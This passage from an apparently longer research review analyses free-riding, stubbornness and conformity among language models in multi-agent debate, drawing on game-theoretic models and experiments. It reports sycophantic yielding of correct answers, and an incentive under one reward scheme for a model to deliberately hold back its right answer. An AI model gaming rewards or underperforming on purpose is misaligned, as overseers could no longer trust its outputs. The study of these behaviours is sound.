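| 4.5 | O+O− with O+S+; S+S− with S+O+ | Exit with Exit; S+S− with S+O+ | Snowdrift: a bold strategy against S+O+ |
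| 9.5 | O+O− with O+O−; S+S− with S+S− | Exit with Exit; S+S− with S+S− | None |

Mutual Exit is trivially an equilibrium in every row, because once one debater refuses to debate, nothing the other does makes any difference. At low truth weights, though, debaters have a real reason to refuse. A debater that exits keeps its random starting beliefs, half of which are true on average. A debater that reached the truth alone would gain 1.5 true beliefs on average and change its mind about 3.6 times. With w = 2.5 those beliefs are worth 3.75, so even in an endless debate it would come out ahead by less than 0.2, and with two turns each it will seldom reach the truth. Handfield and colleagues call this equilibrium an agreement to disagree.

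In the prisoner's dilemma at w = 2.5, the cooperative strategy is S−O−. Early in a debate, nobody holds most of the positions it can remove, so it rules out positions without forcing many revisions. The defector's strategy, S+S+, removes only the immediate neighbours of the speaker's own position. There are at most three of these, so a debater that keeps its position soon runs out of arguments. If these were the only two strategies, both debaters would use S+S+, but when all seventeen are available, the best reply to S+S+ is to leave the debate.

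In the equilibrium most relevant to free-riding, a bold debater keeps attacking its own position (S+S−), while a compromiser argues from its own beliefs to something its partner believes (S+O+). An S+O+ argument removes the speaker's position only if the two debaters disagree about the conclusion. Under the model's rules, a first turn with S+O+ removes the speaker's position 42% of the time, compared with 88% for S+S−. The compromiser changes position less often, but it benefits from every false position that its partner removes. It also benefits from its partner's beliefs, because once the bold debater has reached the truth, every S+O+ argument removes either the compromiser's false position or a neighbouring position that is further from the truth.

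Neither debater gains by changing strategy. If the compromiser became bold too, it would have to revise more, and if the bold debater also started to compromise, the pair would search too little for it to benefit from the change. In any snowdrift game as defined above, the free-rider earns more than the partner doing the work. When debaters don't make mistakes, this kind of equilibrium covers more of the parameter range than any other. The loss in accuracy is modest because one debater is still searching hard.

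Whether the debaters themselves lose anything depends on the truth weight. At w = 3.5, the pair's total payoff would be higher if the compromiser used O−S− instead. The compromiser does at least as well with S+O+, so the bold partner bears the whole loss. At w = 4.5, however, S+S− with S+O+ is one of the pairs with the highest average payoff. Two bold debaters would hold more accurate beliefs, but their additional changes of mind would reduce their payoffs by more than the extra accuracy would raise them. The compromiser is then free-riding from the point of view of someone who wants accurate answers, but not from that of the pair. Handfield and colleagues still count this case as a dilemma. Their definition requires a worse equilibrium in which at least one debater uses S+O+, presumably one where the debaters randomise between the two strategies.

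At w = 9.5, neither debater free-rides. Two debaters that each attacked the other's position would earn as much as two that each attacked their own, but only attacking one's own position is an equilibrium. A debater that values truth this much gains from giving up a false position, so it prefers to spend its turns on its own mistakes rather than its partner's.

Debates in this model are never purely competitive. Handfield and colleagues measured the correlation between the two debaters' payoffs across pairs of strategies, and found that it was positive wherever they could calculate it. Cooperation looks easier in longer debates.

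### Debaters that make mistakes

In an extension, debaters sometimes accept arguments that remove the true position, and a parameter α sets how often. If a speaker has both valid and invalid arguments available, it chooses one at random, giving each invalid argument α times the weight of a valid one. If it has only invalid arguments, it makes one with probability α and otherwise passes.

This makes boldness dangerous. A debater using S+S− that has reached the truth still tries to attack its own position, and the only arguments left are invalid. When α = 0.1 and two bold debaters both hold the true position, it survives ten more turns only 35% of the time. Once it is lost, neither debater can ever be right about all three propositions again. A debater using S+S+ avoids this problem because it never attacks a position it holds.

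In long debates with errors, less argumentative pairs are more accurate than two bold debaters, because it helps to stop arguing at some point. Errors also make debate less attractive. As α rises, Exit becomes the best strategy over a large part of the parameter range, and debaters need a higher truth weight to take part. Among those that do, conservative and compromising strategies become more common.

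A debater that holds back from changing its mind doesn't always harm the group. If AI debaters often accept bad objections, some reluctance to revise could protect right answers as well as wrong ones. This is an inference from the model, which has been solved only for idealised debaters.

### Why caring more about truth can make beliefs less accurate

Accuracy mostly rises with the truth weight, w, but Handfield and colleagues found a range where it falls as w rises, on the border between refusing to debate and the bold–compromise equilibrium. Before looking for equilibria, they discarded weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In this range, that step rules out mutual Exit, and no pair of fixed choices among the remaining strategies is stable. As in rock-paper-scissors, at least one debater could always do better by switching.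 The only equilibria left are mixed, meaning that debaters choose their strategies at random with particular probabilities.

When both debaters randomise, each one's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its options, as in the one-shot search game. In an invented example, debater A can either argue, which means changing its mind three times, or hold back. Arguing gives A one more true belief if B uses a helpful strategy, and none otherwise. Let w be A's truth weight, the number of changes of mind A would accept for one more true belief. A will randomise only if the expected benefit of arguing equals the burden of three changes of mind, so B must be helpful with probability 3/w. If w rises from 4 to 6, that probability must fall from 75% to 50%. How often A argues depends on B's payoffs, so if those stay the same, A argues as often as before but gains a true belief from it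 less often.

The lower probability in this example is the only one at which neither debater would change its behaviour; B is not trying to thwart A. The result is a weaker prediction than the bold–compromise equilibrium because it assumes that the debaters already have exactly the right probabilities, and the model doesn't include any process by which they would reach them.

### Who pays for a refutation

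Unlike in an ordinary public-goods problem, whoever provides the good doesn't necessarily bear its cost. The speaker provides the good by making an argument, and the cost falls on whoever holds the position that the argument removes. Depending on the strategy, that can be the speaker, the partner, both or nobody.

In the car-wash debate, all the debaters start with the same wrong answer. When two debaters hold the same false position, any argument that refutes it forces both to revise, whoever makes it, so neither can avoid a revision by waiting for the other to speak. They can free-ride only after they have moved to different positions. Full initial agreement is rare in the model (one debate in eight, with three propositions) because starting positions are random, but Gorbett and colleagues found that language models' errors are correlated. So if AI debaters leave a shared mistake unexamined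 because they are waiting for one another, the reason is more likely to be the cost of searching, which the model sets at zero, than the cost of revising.

Two debaters who share a false position can get stuck on it if both use S+O+, because a speaker using S+O+ can't remove its own position unless the debaters disagree about something. They remove the neighbouring positions and keep the false one. This happens because neither has a strategy that questions what they agree on, not because one is exploiting the other.

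The limited choice of strategies also contributes to the dilemma. Removing a position that nobody holds doesn't require either debater to change their mind. If debaters could choose their targets freely, they could clear away all the unoccupied false positions first, and then each would have only a few changes to make. They might still disagree about whose position should fall first, since the first to move could land on the other's false position. But they could do most of the clearing without either of them changing position, so neither would need to leave it to the other. Handfield and colleagues point out that their strategies don't allow this targeting. Time would still be short, because if both debaters start from different false positions, there are five other false positions to clear, and at δ = 0.8 only a third of debates last five turns.

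Strategies are also fixed for the whole debate, so a debater can't stop arguing when it notices its partner holding back. This rules out both the threats that Hörner and colleagues studied and the turn-taking in the slot-machine games. Because the model has only two debaters, it can't show whether free-riding gets worse in larger groups, as it does in the one-shot search game.

All arguments in the model of Handfield and colleagues are deductive and can only rule positions out. Nobody can offer evidence that makes a position more likely, and nobody can answer an objection. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) simulates a debate in which both restrictions are looser. Its scientists explore rival theories, and one who finds an objection to a hypothesis looks for a counterargument to defend it. Every few rounds the scientists compare how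 many defended arguments each theory has, and they may switch to a rival that is doing much better. Holding on to a view after an objection can therefore be part of the search, since a defence may exist. In Handfield and colleagues' model every objection is final, so holding on can only be a way to avoid the cost of changing one's mind.

Borg and colleagues also model a different cost, which is the exploration time a scientist loses when it receives information from others. Groups that shared nothing still did worst. Some of the simulated scientists were biased and withheld objections to their own theory. When everyone in a group worked on the same theory, this withholding made the community less likely to end up favouring the best one. The scientists follow fixed rules and receive no payoff, so the simulation can't show whether they would choose to withhold information.

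### How robust the results are

Many settings have several equilibria, so the reported accuracy depends on which one the debaters reach. Handfield and colleagues assume that an "epistemic planner" steers the debaters to the most accurate one. This is generous, especially as mutual Exit is always an equilibrium when all seventeen strategies are available. Selecting the equilibrium with the highest payoffs for the debaters instead gave broadly similar results, and accuracy still fell as the truth weight rose over part of its range. Both selection rules are optimistic, and neither covers debaters that get stuck in a bad equilibrium because each expects the other to refuse.

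The exact calculation works only for small debates, because four propositions already produce about 2.5 million states. For larger debates, Handfield and colleagues estimated the payoffs by simulating at least 200,000 debates for each pair of strategies. Across a wide range of settings, when two strategies formed a dilemma, the cooperative one did more to find the truth. The team ran these robustness checks itself, and as of June 2026, Handfield's list of publications on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, included no journal version of the paper.

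The equilibria depend heavily on the settings. At one debate length, as the truth weight w rises from 2.5 to 9.5, the debaters go from refusing to argue, to only one of them making an effort, to both searching as hard as they can. Using the model to predict whether a particular pair of debaters will free-ride therefore requires an estimate of their truth weight, and it is unclear whether AI systems have a truth weight at all.

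### Earlier debate simulations

The positions and arguments come from Gregor Betz's book *Debate Dynamics* (2013), which used simulations to study whether controversy leads debaters to truth and consensus. Betz gave the debaters one of four strategies. With Fortify, a debater argues from its own beliefs to something else it believes, much like S+S+. With Convert, it argues from its opponent's beliefs to something it believes itself, much like O+S+. Attack is a narrower version of Fortify, and Undercut is a narrower version of Convert. Both require that the opponent reject the conclusion.

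None of Betz's four strategies removes the speaker's own position. Handfield and colleagues added strategies that do, and payoffs that give debaters a reason to prefer one strategy to another. Without both additions, there would be no hard-working partner to free-ride on. Handfield and colleagues also let debates stall, whereas Betz's debaters switched to random arguments when their strategy offered no more, and continued until few enough positions were left.

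Kopecky (2022) extended this kind of simulation to larger groups in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*. When two camps started out completely opposed, agents that argued from the other side's beliefs brought polarisation down to a medium level, while agents that argued from their own beliefs stayed polarised. As in Betz's simulations, the agents were assigned their strategies and faced no penalty for arguing from the other side's beliefs.

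Betz (2021), in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics*, replaced the logical formulas with English text written by language models. When the agents only reacted to existing contributions, they polarised if they favoured arguments that confirmed their views or listened mainly to like-minded agents. When they wrote new contributions, the conversation's course depended mostly on what kind of authors they were. This supports the idea that a debate's outcome depends on who produces new arguments, but the agents had no payoffs, so the simulations don't test free-riding.

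### Epistemic free-riding in philosophy

Philosophers had described free-riding on other people's thinking well before this model. *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (List and Pettit, 2004) describes how it can arise in groups whose members understand the Condorcet jury theorem. Members may conclude that a large group will do fine without their effort and rely on the others' judgment. Their judgments are then not independent, so the theorem no longer applies. These members free-ride because they trust the group, whereas debaters in the model do so because they don't want to revise their views.

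In *Epistemic Free Riding*, Dunn argues that the interests of a group and its members can conflict even when changing one's mind isn't costly. Drawing on experiments on group problem-solving, Dunn argues that groups will often face cases where holding a certain belief is best for each member's own pursuit of truth, but the group does worse if everyone holds it. In Handfield and colleagues' model, by contrast, the dilemma at δ = 0.8 disappears once debaters care enough about truth. If Dunn is right, making debaters care more about the accuracy of their own beliefs won't always remove the conflict.

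Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) called the general idea that what is rational for individuals can differ from what is rational for their group the "independence thesis". *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky, 2025) collects examples from the history of science, including the blue LED. In the 1990s the evidence favoured making it from zinc compounds, and researchers called the alternative, gallium compounds, hopeless. The blue LED's own inventor described gallium as a gamble. If every researcher had worked on the material the evidence then favoured, nobody would have tried gallium compounds, which manufacturers now use.

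## Whether language models pay a cost for changing their answers

In Handfield and colleagues' payoff, u = w·v − d, a debater's only reason to hold back is d, the number of changes of mind. A language model would need a different reason, which could be a training reward that penalises changed answers, a penalty for the work of redoing a solution, or a learned tendency to stand by a first answer. Each of these exists in some form, though mostly outside debate. In debates, models more often give up an answer too easily than keep it too long.

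### Rewards that penalise changed answers

Developers have a practical reason to discourage revision. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, and much of that text is checking and revising. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) examined four such models and found that over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was right. They then trained smaller models with a reward that depends on what a revision achieves.

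The table compares that reward with two others. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to respond to criticism. SCoRe, a method Kumar and colleagues published in 2024, has a model answer twice, with a warning in between that the first answer may contain an error. The figures for SCoRe come from the version in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), where the second answer earns r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if wrong.

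| First answer → final answer | Han and colleagues' revision reward | ReCrit | SCoRe, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | Bonus | Strongest reward | 11 |
| Wrong → a different wrong answer | Mild penalty | Weak penalty | 0 |
| Right → right, after a rewrite | Penalty | Weaker reward | 1 |
| Right → wrong | Strong penalty | Strongest penalty | −10 |
| Wrong answer left alone | 0 | Weak penalty | 0 |
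| Right answer left alone | 0 | Weaker reward | 1 |

Only Han and colleagues penalize revision itself. Under their reward, as in Handfield and colleagues' model, swapping one wrong answer for another is worse than keeping the first. But a successful correction earns a bonus on top of the reward for being right, and Handfield and colleagues' model has no such bonus.

The effect depends on the weights. Suppose a model's revisions fix half of its wrong answers and spoil a fifth of its right ones. If it earns 1 point for a right final answer and nothing else counts, it should revise whenever its answer has more than a 29% chance of being wrong. Adding revision rewards of +1, −0.2, −0.4 and −1 for the first four rows of the table raises that threshold to 44%. (These weights are invented, and a big enough bonus for corrections would lower the threshold instead.)

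SCoRe's bonus leaves the threshold at 29%. The first answer's reward, r₁, is already fixed when the model gives its second answer, so the bonus only makes the second answer count eleven times as much. Over both attempts, though, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points, while two right answers earn 2, so the model has a reason to save its right answer for the second attempt, as if revising itself earned points. An earlier training stage works against this by keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have said.

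These documented penalties for changing an answer apply to a model that revises its own work or responds to a critic. A model trained with them may also resist its partners in a debate, but this is an inference.

### Charges for reworking a solution

The closest documented penalty for revising an answer is a penalty for needing more attempts. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by telling them to try again after each wrong answer. A right answer on attempt t receives a reward of γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, the reward is 0.8 for success on the first attempt and 0.51 on the third.

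This reward penalises a model for delay but not for changing its answer, since repeating a wrong answer loses as much time as trying a new one. Liu and colleagues also penalise repeated answers by subtracting λ(1 − E/T), where E is the number of different answers in T attempts and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model that gives the same answer five times loses 0.8λ, while one that gives five different answers loses nothing.

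Pulici and colleagues' length adjustment comes closer to a penalty per token (the word fragments that models read and write), and it does apply to debaters. But it covers the whole answer, so it penalises a long defence of an old answer as much as an equally long correction. A training scheme could penalise only the tokens used to change an answer, but none of these schemes does.

### Standing by a first answer

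The best evidence for a learned tendency comes from an experiment that sometimes hid a language model's earlier answer from it. This would be impossible with people, but a language model has access to its earlier answer only if the answer is in the text it receives. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt gave Gemma advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Half of the second prompts showed Gemma its first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx".

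Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, so Gemma was favouring its own answer and not just any answer it could see. GPT-4o and o1-preview, a reasoning model, showed the same bias.

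This looks like a revision cost, but it may not be one. Suppose a debater with truth weight w thinks its answer to a two-option question is right with probability p. Switching raises its expected number of true beliefs by 1 − 2p, so it should switch only if

w(1 − 2p) > 1.

With w = 2.5, a debater should keep its answer until p falls below 30%. A revision cost would therefore lead it to keep some answers it believes are probably wrong. Kumaran and colleagues instead found that seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. They calculated confidence from the same output probabilities that produce the answer, so the experiment shows a tendency to keep answers but can't establish whether this comes from believing them or from a cost of changing them.

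The same experiment also showed the opposite failing. Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out how much opposing advice should have lowered Gemma's confidence. For example, if a model is 80% sure and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in the example to 37%, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer changed its confidence by close to the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to defer to others, but they didn't test this.

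In a debate, each model usually sees its own answer along with the others'. If all three models in the car-wash debate answer "walk", nothing contradicts them, so only their tendency to keep their own answers has an effect. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see that answer and the adviser agreed with it. If one model disagreed, the tendency to overreact to contradiction would also have an effect.

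A model can also repeat itself without favouring its earlier answer at all. Liu and colleagues trained a model with rewards for single answers and then kept telling it to try again. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. They explain this by the way such training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts match with probability

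Σ q(y)² ≥ e^(−H),

where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will repeat itself at least 81% of the time, even if nothing in its training ever charged it for changing.

### How often debaters change their answers

*The Cost of Consensus* measures how answers change in groups of ten copies of the same model. The copies answered hard mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) and university-level questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard). In each of two further rounds, every copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning, along with a warning that they might be wrong. The group's answer was the most common one after the third round. For comparison, copies in other groups got the same instructions to revise but saw only their own previous answers.

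The three models without long reasoning, all with 7–8 billion parameters, changed their answers 20–70% of the time. The table compares debate with isolated self-correction and shows how often debaters gave up a right answer or corrected a wrong one. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, self-correction | Right answers given up in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
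|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Self-correction was more accurate than debate in every row, although Llama's differences are small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the extreme case of Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten copies initially had the right answer to 57% of the problems. After three rounds, the figure was 67% for copies working alone and 53% for debaters, so debate lost right answers that the group had already found.

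The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B changed only 2.2–6.1% of its answers from one round to the next. *The Cost of Consensus* attributes this to the model's longer reasoning, which may anchor it. But its copies also seldom disagreed. On GSM-Hard, a vote before any discussion was right 73% of the time, and at least one copy was right 75% of the time. A copy that seldom sees a different answer has little reason to change its own, so the low rate is weak evidence of a cost to changing answers. On MMLU-Hard, debate raised the model's accuracy from 86% to 90%, compared with 87% for self-correction, but the test had only 100 questions.

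The paper's "sycophancy" rates count every debater whose answer matches the most common answer of the previous round, including those that held it all along. A high rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that debaters changed their answers. The rates reach 95.4% for a model with 32 billion parameters, and the reasoning model scores 93.8–97.4% while hardly ever changing its answer.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the change in debaters' answers is due to other debaters. They gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again in three separate conditions, starting from its own first answer each time: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

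GPT-4o changed its answer 37% of the time when it reconsidered alone, so any cost of revising was low enough for a request to think again to outweigh it. Of the answers it kept after reconsidering, it replaced 29.3% with another copy's answer when it saw only the other copies' choices and not their reasons. Rates of revision varied widely between models. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. They also varied with the wording of the prompt. On another test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked simply to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A single truth weight could not describe all of these results.

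Of the answers that the copies kept when they reconsidered alone but changed when they saw the others' choices, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. But a majority vote on each of the full set of 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reported worse results. It combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into ten different groups of three, and compared each group's vote on its first answers with its vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions in seven groups and on school mathematics in four. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was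 on general knowledge in a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistrals.

Overall, debaters changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when nobody else agreed with it, which is the position of a debater that has just found something new. Wynn and colleagues then told the models to maximise their payoff, which would be 1 for each correct answer and nothing otherwise. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what a training reward would do.

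*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compares how much a model is influenced by other debaters' answers and by its own. Across four models and three tests, the other debaters' answers usually had more influence. Mistral-7B on school mathematics was an exception.

These studies mark answers as right or wrong, whereas Handfield and colleagues count how many beliefs change. *Beyond Correctness* comes closer to their approach by using puzzles whose answers are coloured grids, so an answer can be nearly right. Models were more likely to revise a grid the further it was from the correct one, and when they revised a wrong grid, the new one was usually closer to correct, even if still wrong. They were most likely to give up a correct grid when the other models' wrong grids were nearly correct.

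Revision therefore seems to improve accuracy more for these models than for Handfield and colleagues' debaters, who on average gain little from their first forced move. But a revision cost would depend on how far a model moves from its own answer, not on how far that answer is from the truth. To detect such a cost, an experimenter would have to offer a model two equally well-supported alternatives, one close to its own answer and one far away, and see whether it prefers the closer one.

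### Yielding without searching

A language model that gives in this readily behaves as if revision had no cost, or were even rewarded. Removing the revision cost would remove the reason for free-riding in Handfield and colleagues' model, but not in the one-shot search game, where searching still has a cost. In that game, with five debaters, lowering the revision cost from 2 to 0 reduces the chance that nobody searches only from 18% to 13%.

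Being able to revise answers freely also makes another kind of free-riding easier. Unlike Handfield and colleagues' debaters, a language model can choose to adopt its partner's answer. If searching takes effort and changing its answer doesn't, the model can wait, copy its partner, and get the benefit of the search with almost no effort.

Hao and colleagues found that when GPT-4o saw only the others' answers, 12% of its changes were to an answer none of them had given. When it also saw their reasoning, this fell to 1.4%, or 38 of about 2,600 changes. The models therefore switched almost entirely to answers another model had already given. This may be sensible if one of those answers is right, but 49% of the copies that were wrong and stood by their answer when reconsidering alone had no partner with the right answer. In another experiment, with four invented partners, GPT-4o ended up right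 5.6% of the time when no partner gave the right answer, 14.0% when one did and 61.2% when two did.

None of this proves that the models were free-riding. They may have stopped proposing new answers because the reasoning they read convinced them, and they may have saved nothing by leaving the search to other models.

Yielding can also weaken the incentive to search, because it can waste what a search finds. On GSM-Hard, Ministral gave up right answers 70% of the time. Suppose that one debater in a group of five finds the right answer but drops it at that rate before anyone else adopts it. In the one-shot search game with free revision, each search is then worth 30% as much to everyone, and the chance that nobody searches rises from 13% to 60%. This calculation assumes self-interested debaters that anticipate the loss, so applying it to language models is an inference.

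Copying is most dangerous when debaters share a mistake. Estornell and Liu show mathematically that a debate between similar models can converge on the majority's opinion, even when that opinion is a common misconception. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that the group settles on a shared bias once conformity passes a critical level.

### Telling copying, stubbornness and free-riding apart

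Suppose the three models in the car-wash debate open with "walk", "walk" and "drive". In the next round, one of the models that said "walk" writes, "I agree that walking is best." It might be copying the other model that said "walk", refusing to give up its own answer, or leaving it to others to work out who is right. An observer can't tell which from the sentence alone, and has to look at what came before it and then rerun the debate with something changed.

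| Behaviour | What to look for in the transcript | A rerun that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The model switches to an answer that another has just given, without a reason that bears on the question | Ask it to reconsider without seeing the others. If it is copying, it keeps its first answer |
| Stubbornness | The model keeps its answer after a sound objection and doesn't reply to it | Present its answer as another model's. If it is favouring its own, it now switches |
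| Free-riding | The model offers no new answers or objections, but uses the ones that others find | Let it expect no useful help. If it is free-riding, it now searches more |

Rating the arguments can help show why a debater changes or keeps its answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) has a separate model score each argument from 1 to 4, then checks whether debaters follow the arguments that scored 3 or 4. A debater that switches after a weak argument is probably copying, and one that keeps its answer after a strong argument is probably being stubborn, unless it has a good reply.

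*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) measures who contributes by counting a message as useful only if it addresses a specific claim, gives reasons beyond agreement and adds something that could guide the next revision. It also compares how readily debaters correct wrong answers with how readily they overturn right ones. This comparison matters because a change in the overall rate of switching can be misleading. When Hao and colleagues prompted the copies that were most likely to switch to be more independent, harmful and helpful switches both fell, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

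Free-riding is the hardest of the three to establish, because a model that adds nothing may be unable to contribute. The evidence has to come from a comparison. Hoelzemann and Klein compared people's behavior when their partners' results were informative and when they were not. *The Cost of Consensus* includes a rough equivalent, in which each copy of a model reads reasoning about unrelated problems instead of the one it is solving. In that condition, at least one copy of Qwen2.5-7B ended with the right answer 90% of the time on MMLU-Hard, compared with 74% in an ordinary debate.

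Free-riding would produce a gap in this direction, but so would copying, since debaters that read relevant answers can all converge on the same wrong one. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to measure how much each model searches before it reads anything from the others, and vary only whether it expects their findings later. Copying couldn't explain a model searching less when it expects help, because the model would have nothing to copy yet.

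## How training rewards decide whether free-riding is an equilibrium

Training can teach a model to leave searching to others only if searching less sometimes earns it a higher reward. In the one-shot search game, searching lowers the searcher's payoff by c, and each debater gains B on average if anybody searches. The reward formula sets both c and B for a trained debater. If the formula ignores tokens, c is zero even for a search that runs to ten thousand tokens. A debater also gets no extra reward for a discovery that corrects four others if the formula counts only its own answer.

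The table lists six kinds of reward and the game each one creates. These pairings follow from the search game, so applying them to a real training run is an inference.

| What a debater's reward counts | Game | What happens to free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | Searching never hurts, but adds nothing if someone else searches | No reason to avoid searching, sometimes little reason to do it |
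| Its own answer, minus its own costs | Snowdrift if B is above c, prisoner's dilemma if B is between c/N and c | Survives |
| The group's result, minus its own costs | The same two games | Survives, and can get worse |
| The group's result, minus everyone's costs | Common interest | Vanishes, but efforts can overlap or never start |
| Winning before a judge | Zero-sum contest | Vanishes between opponents, who search for what persuades |
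| Agreeing with the others | Coordination | Nobody wants what a search would find |

### Scoring each debater on its own answer

The simplest reward gives a debater 1 point if its final answer is right and ignores costs. As long as searching doesn't mislead it, the debater can't lose by searching. But its search changes its reward only if no other debater searches, so its incentive to search may be weak. With five debaters who each search half the time, that happens in one of every 16 debates on average. Training would still push them to search more, but only a sixteenth as strongly as it would push a debater working alone. It is also an equilibrium for one debater to always search and the other four never to search, because searching would neither raise nor lower the four's rewards.

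Once the formula deducts a penalty for a debater's own effort, free-riding becomes advantageous again. The length adjustment that Pulici and colleagues used is a penalty of this kind, although their generators can't wait for one another because they answer before reading anyone else's work. A debater that reads the others' answers before settling on its own would have a second reason to search less, since another debater may do the searching.

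### Scoring the group

A shared reward gives every agent the same score for the group's result. This removes free-riding only if the agents also share the losses from searching. Suppose every debater receives B when the group gets the right answer, but each loses c for its own search. In the search game, everyone adopts the right answer once somebody finds it, so each debater's net reward is the same as under individual scoring, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

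The shared score can make it more likely that nobody searches. With five debaters, B = 3.2 and c = 0.8, the chance that nobody searches is 3% under individual scoring when free-riders adopt a searcher's answer only 80% of the time, because the searcher is more likely to be right than they are. If the reward depends on the majority's answer instead, the chance rises to 17%, because the searcher does the extra work but gets the same score as everyone else. The incentive to search depends on the searcher's private share, the part of the group's gain that the reward credits to the agent whose effort produced it.

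Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, pooled the costs as well. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model and gave every copy the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × T/(NL)),

where S is 1 if at least one copy reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, T is the number of tokens the whole team writes, and L is each copy's token allowance. A copy that spends its entire allowance on a search takes a sixteenth off a successful team's reward. If the formula counted only the copy's own tokens, the same search would take a quarter off that copy's reward. Suppose the other three copies write hardly anything, and the team has a 60% chance of success without the search. With pooled costs, the search pays if it raises the chance above 64%. With private costs, it pays only above 80%.

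A shared deadline is another way to spread the burden of exploration across agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents, all running on the same weights. A training run's time limit grew from two hours to just over five, and all the agents' outputs received the same score, based on what the organisation had earned by the deadline. An agent that checked another agent's work therefore used up shared time. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Such reviews are a form of exploration, but the study had no comparison group with individual rewards, so the collective score may not have caused the rise.

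### Copies that share one set of weights

Debaters are often copies of one model, and training them together updates a single set of weights. Free-riding may still arise in this setup. Any change that makes one copy search less makes all of them search less, but the update may not reflect that.

Policy-gradient methods, a standard way to train language models by reward, make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Write aᵢ for copy i's action, rᵢ for its reward and π for the shared policy. If each copy's own reward reinforces its action, the average update is

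Σᵢ E[rᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ)].

If the summed reward reinforces every action, it is

Σᵢ E[(r₁ + … + r_N) ∇log π(aᵢ)].

Here ∇log π(aᵢ) is the change in the weights that would make aᵢ more likely, and E averages over many debates. The second expression equals the gradient of the expected total reward, so training tends to increase total welfare. The first leaves out the effect of each copy's action on the other copies' rewards. It treats the other copies as a fixed part of the environment, even though the same update changes them too.

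To find where each kind of training comes to rest, suppose that one copy searches with probability y and the other N − 1 search with probability x. The first copy's expected payoff is

U = B(1 − (1 − y)(1 − x)^(N−1)) − cy.

Own rewards change y in proportion to the slope of U with respect to y, which is

B(1 − x)^(N−1) − c.

Because the copies share weights, x changes along with y. Training stops when (1 − x)^(N−1) = c/B, the condition for the selfish equilibrium in which every debater searches with the same probability. Summed rewards also count the benefit to the other N − 1 copies, so the slope becomes

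NB(1 − x)^(N−1) − c,

and training stops when (1 − x)^(N−1) = c/(NB). Sharing out costs equally gives the same stopping point, because it only divides the summed reward by N.

The table shows the results for N = 5, B = 3.2 and c = 0.8. The payoffs in the last column are net of search costs, even where the training reward did not include them.

| Training reward | How often each copy searches | Nobody searches | Two or more search | Payoff per copy |
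|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, costs ignored | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.40 |
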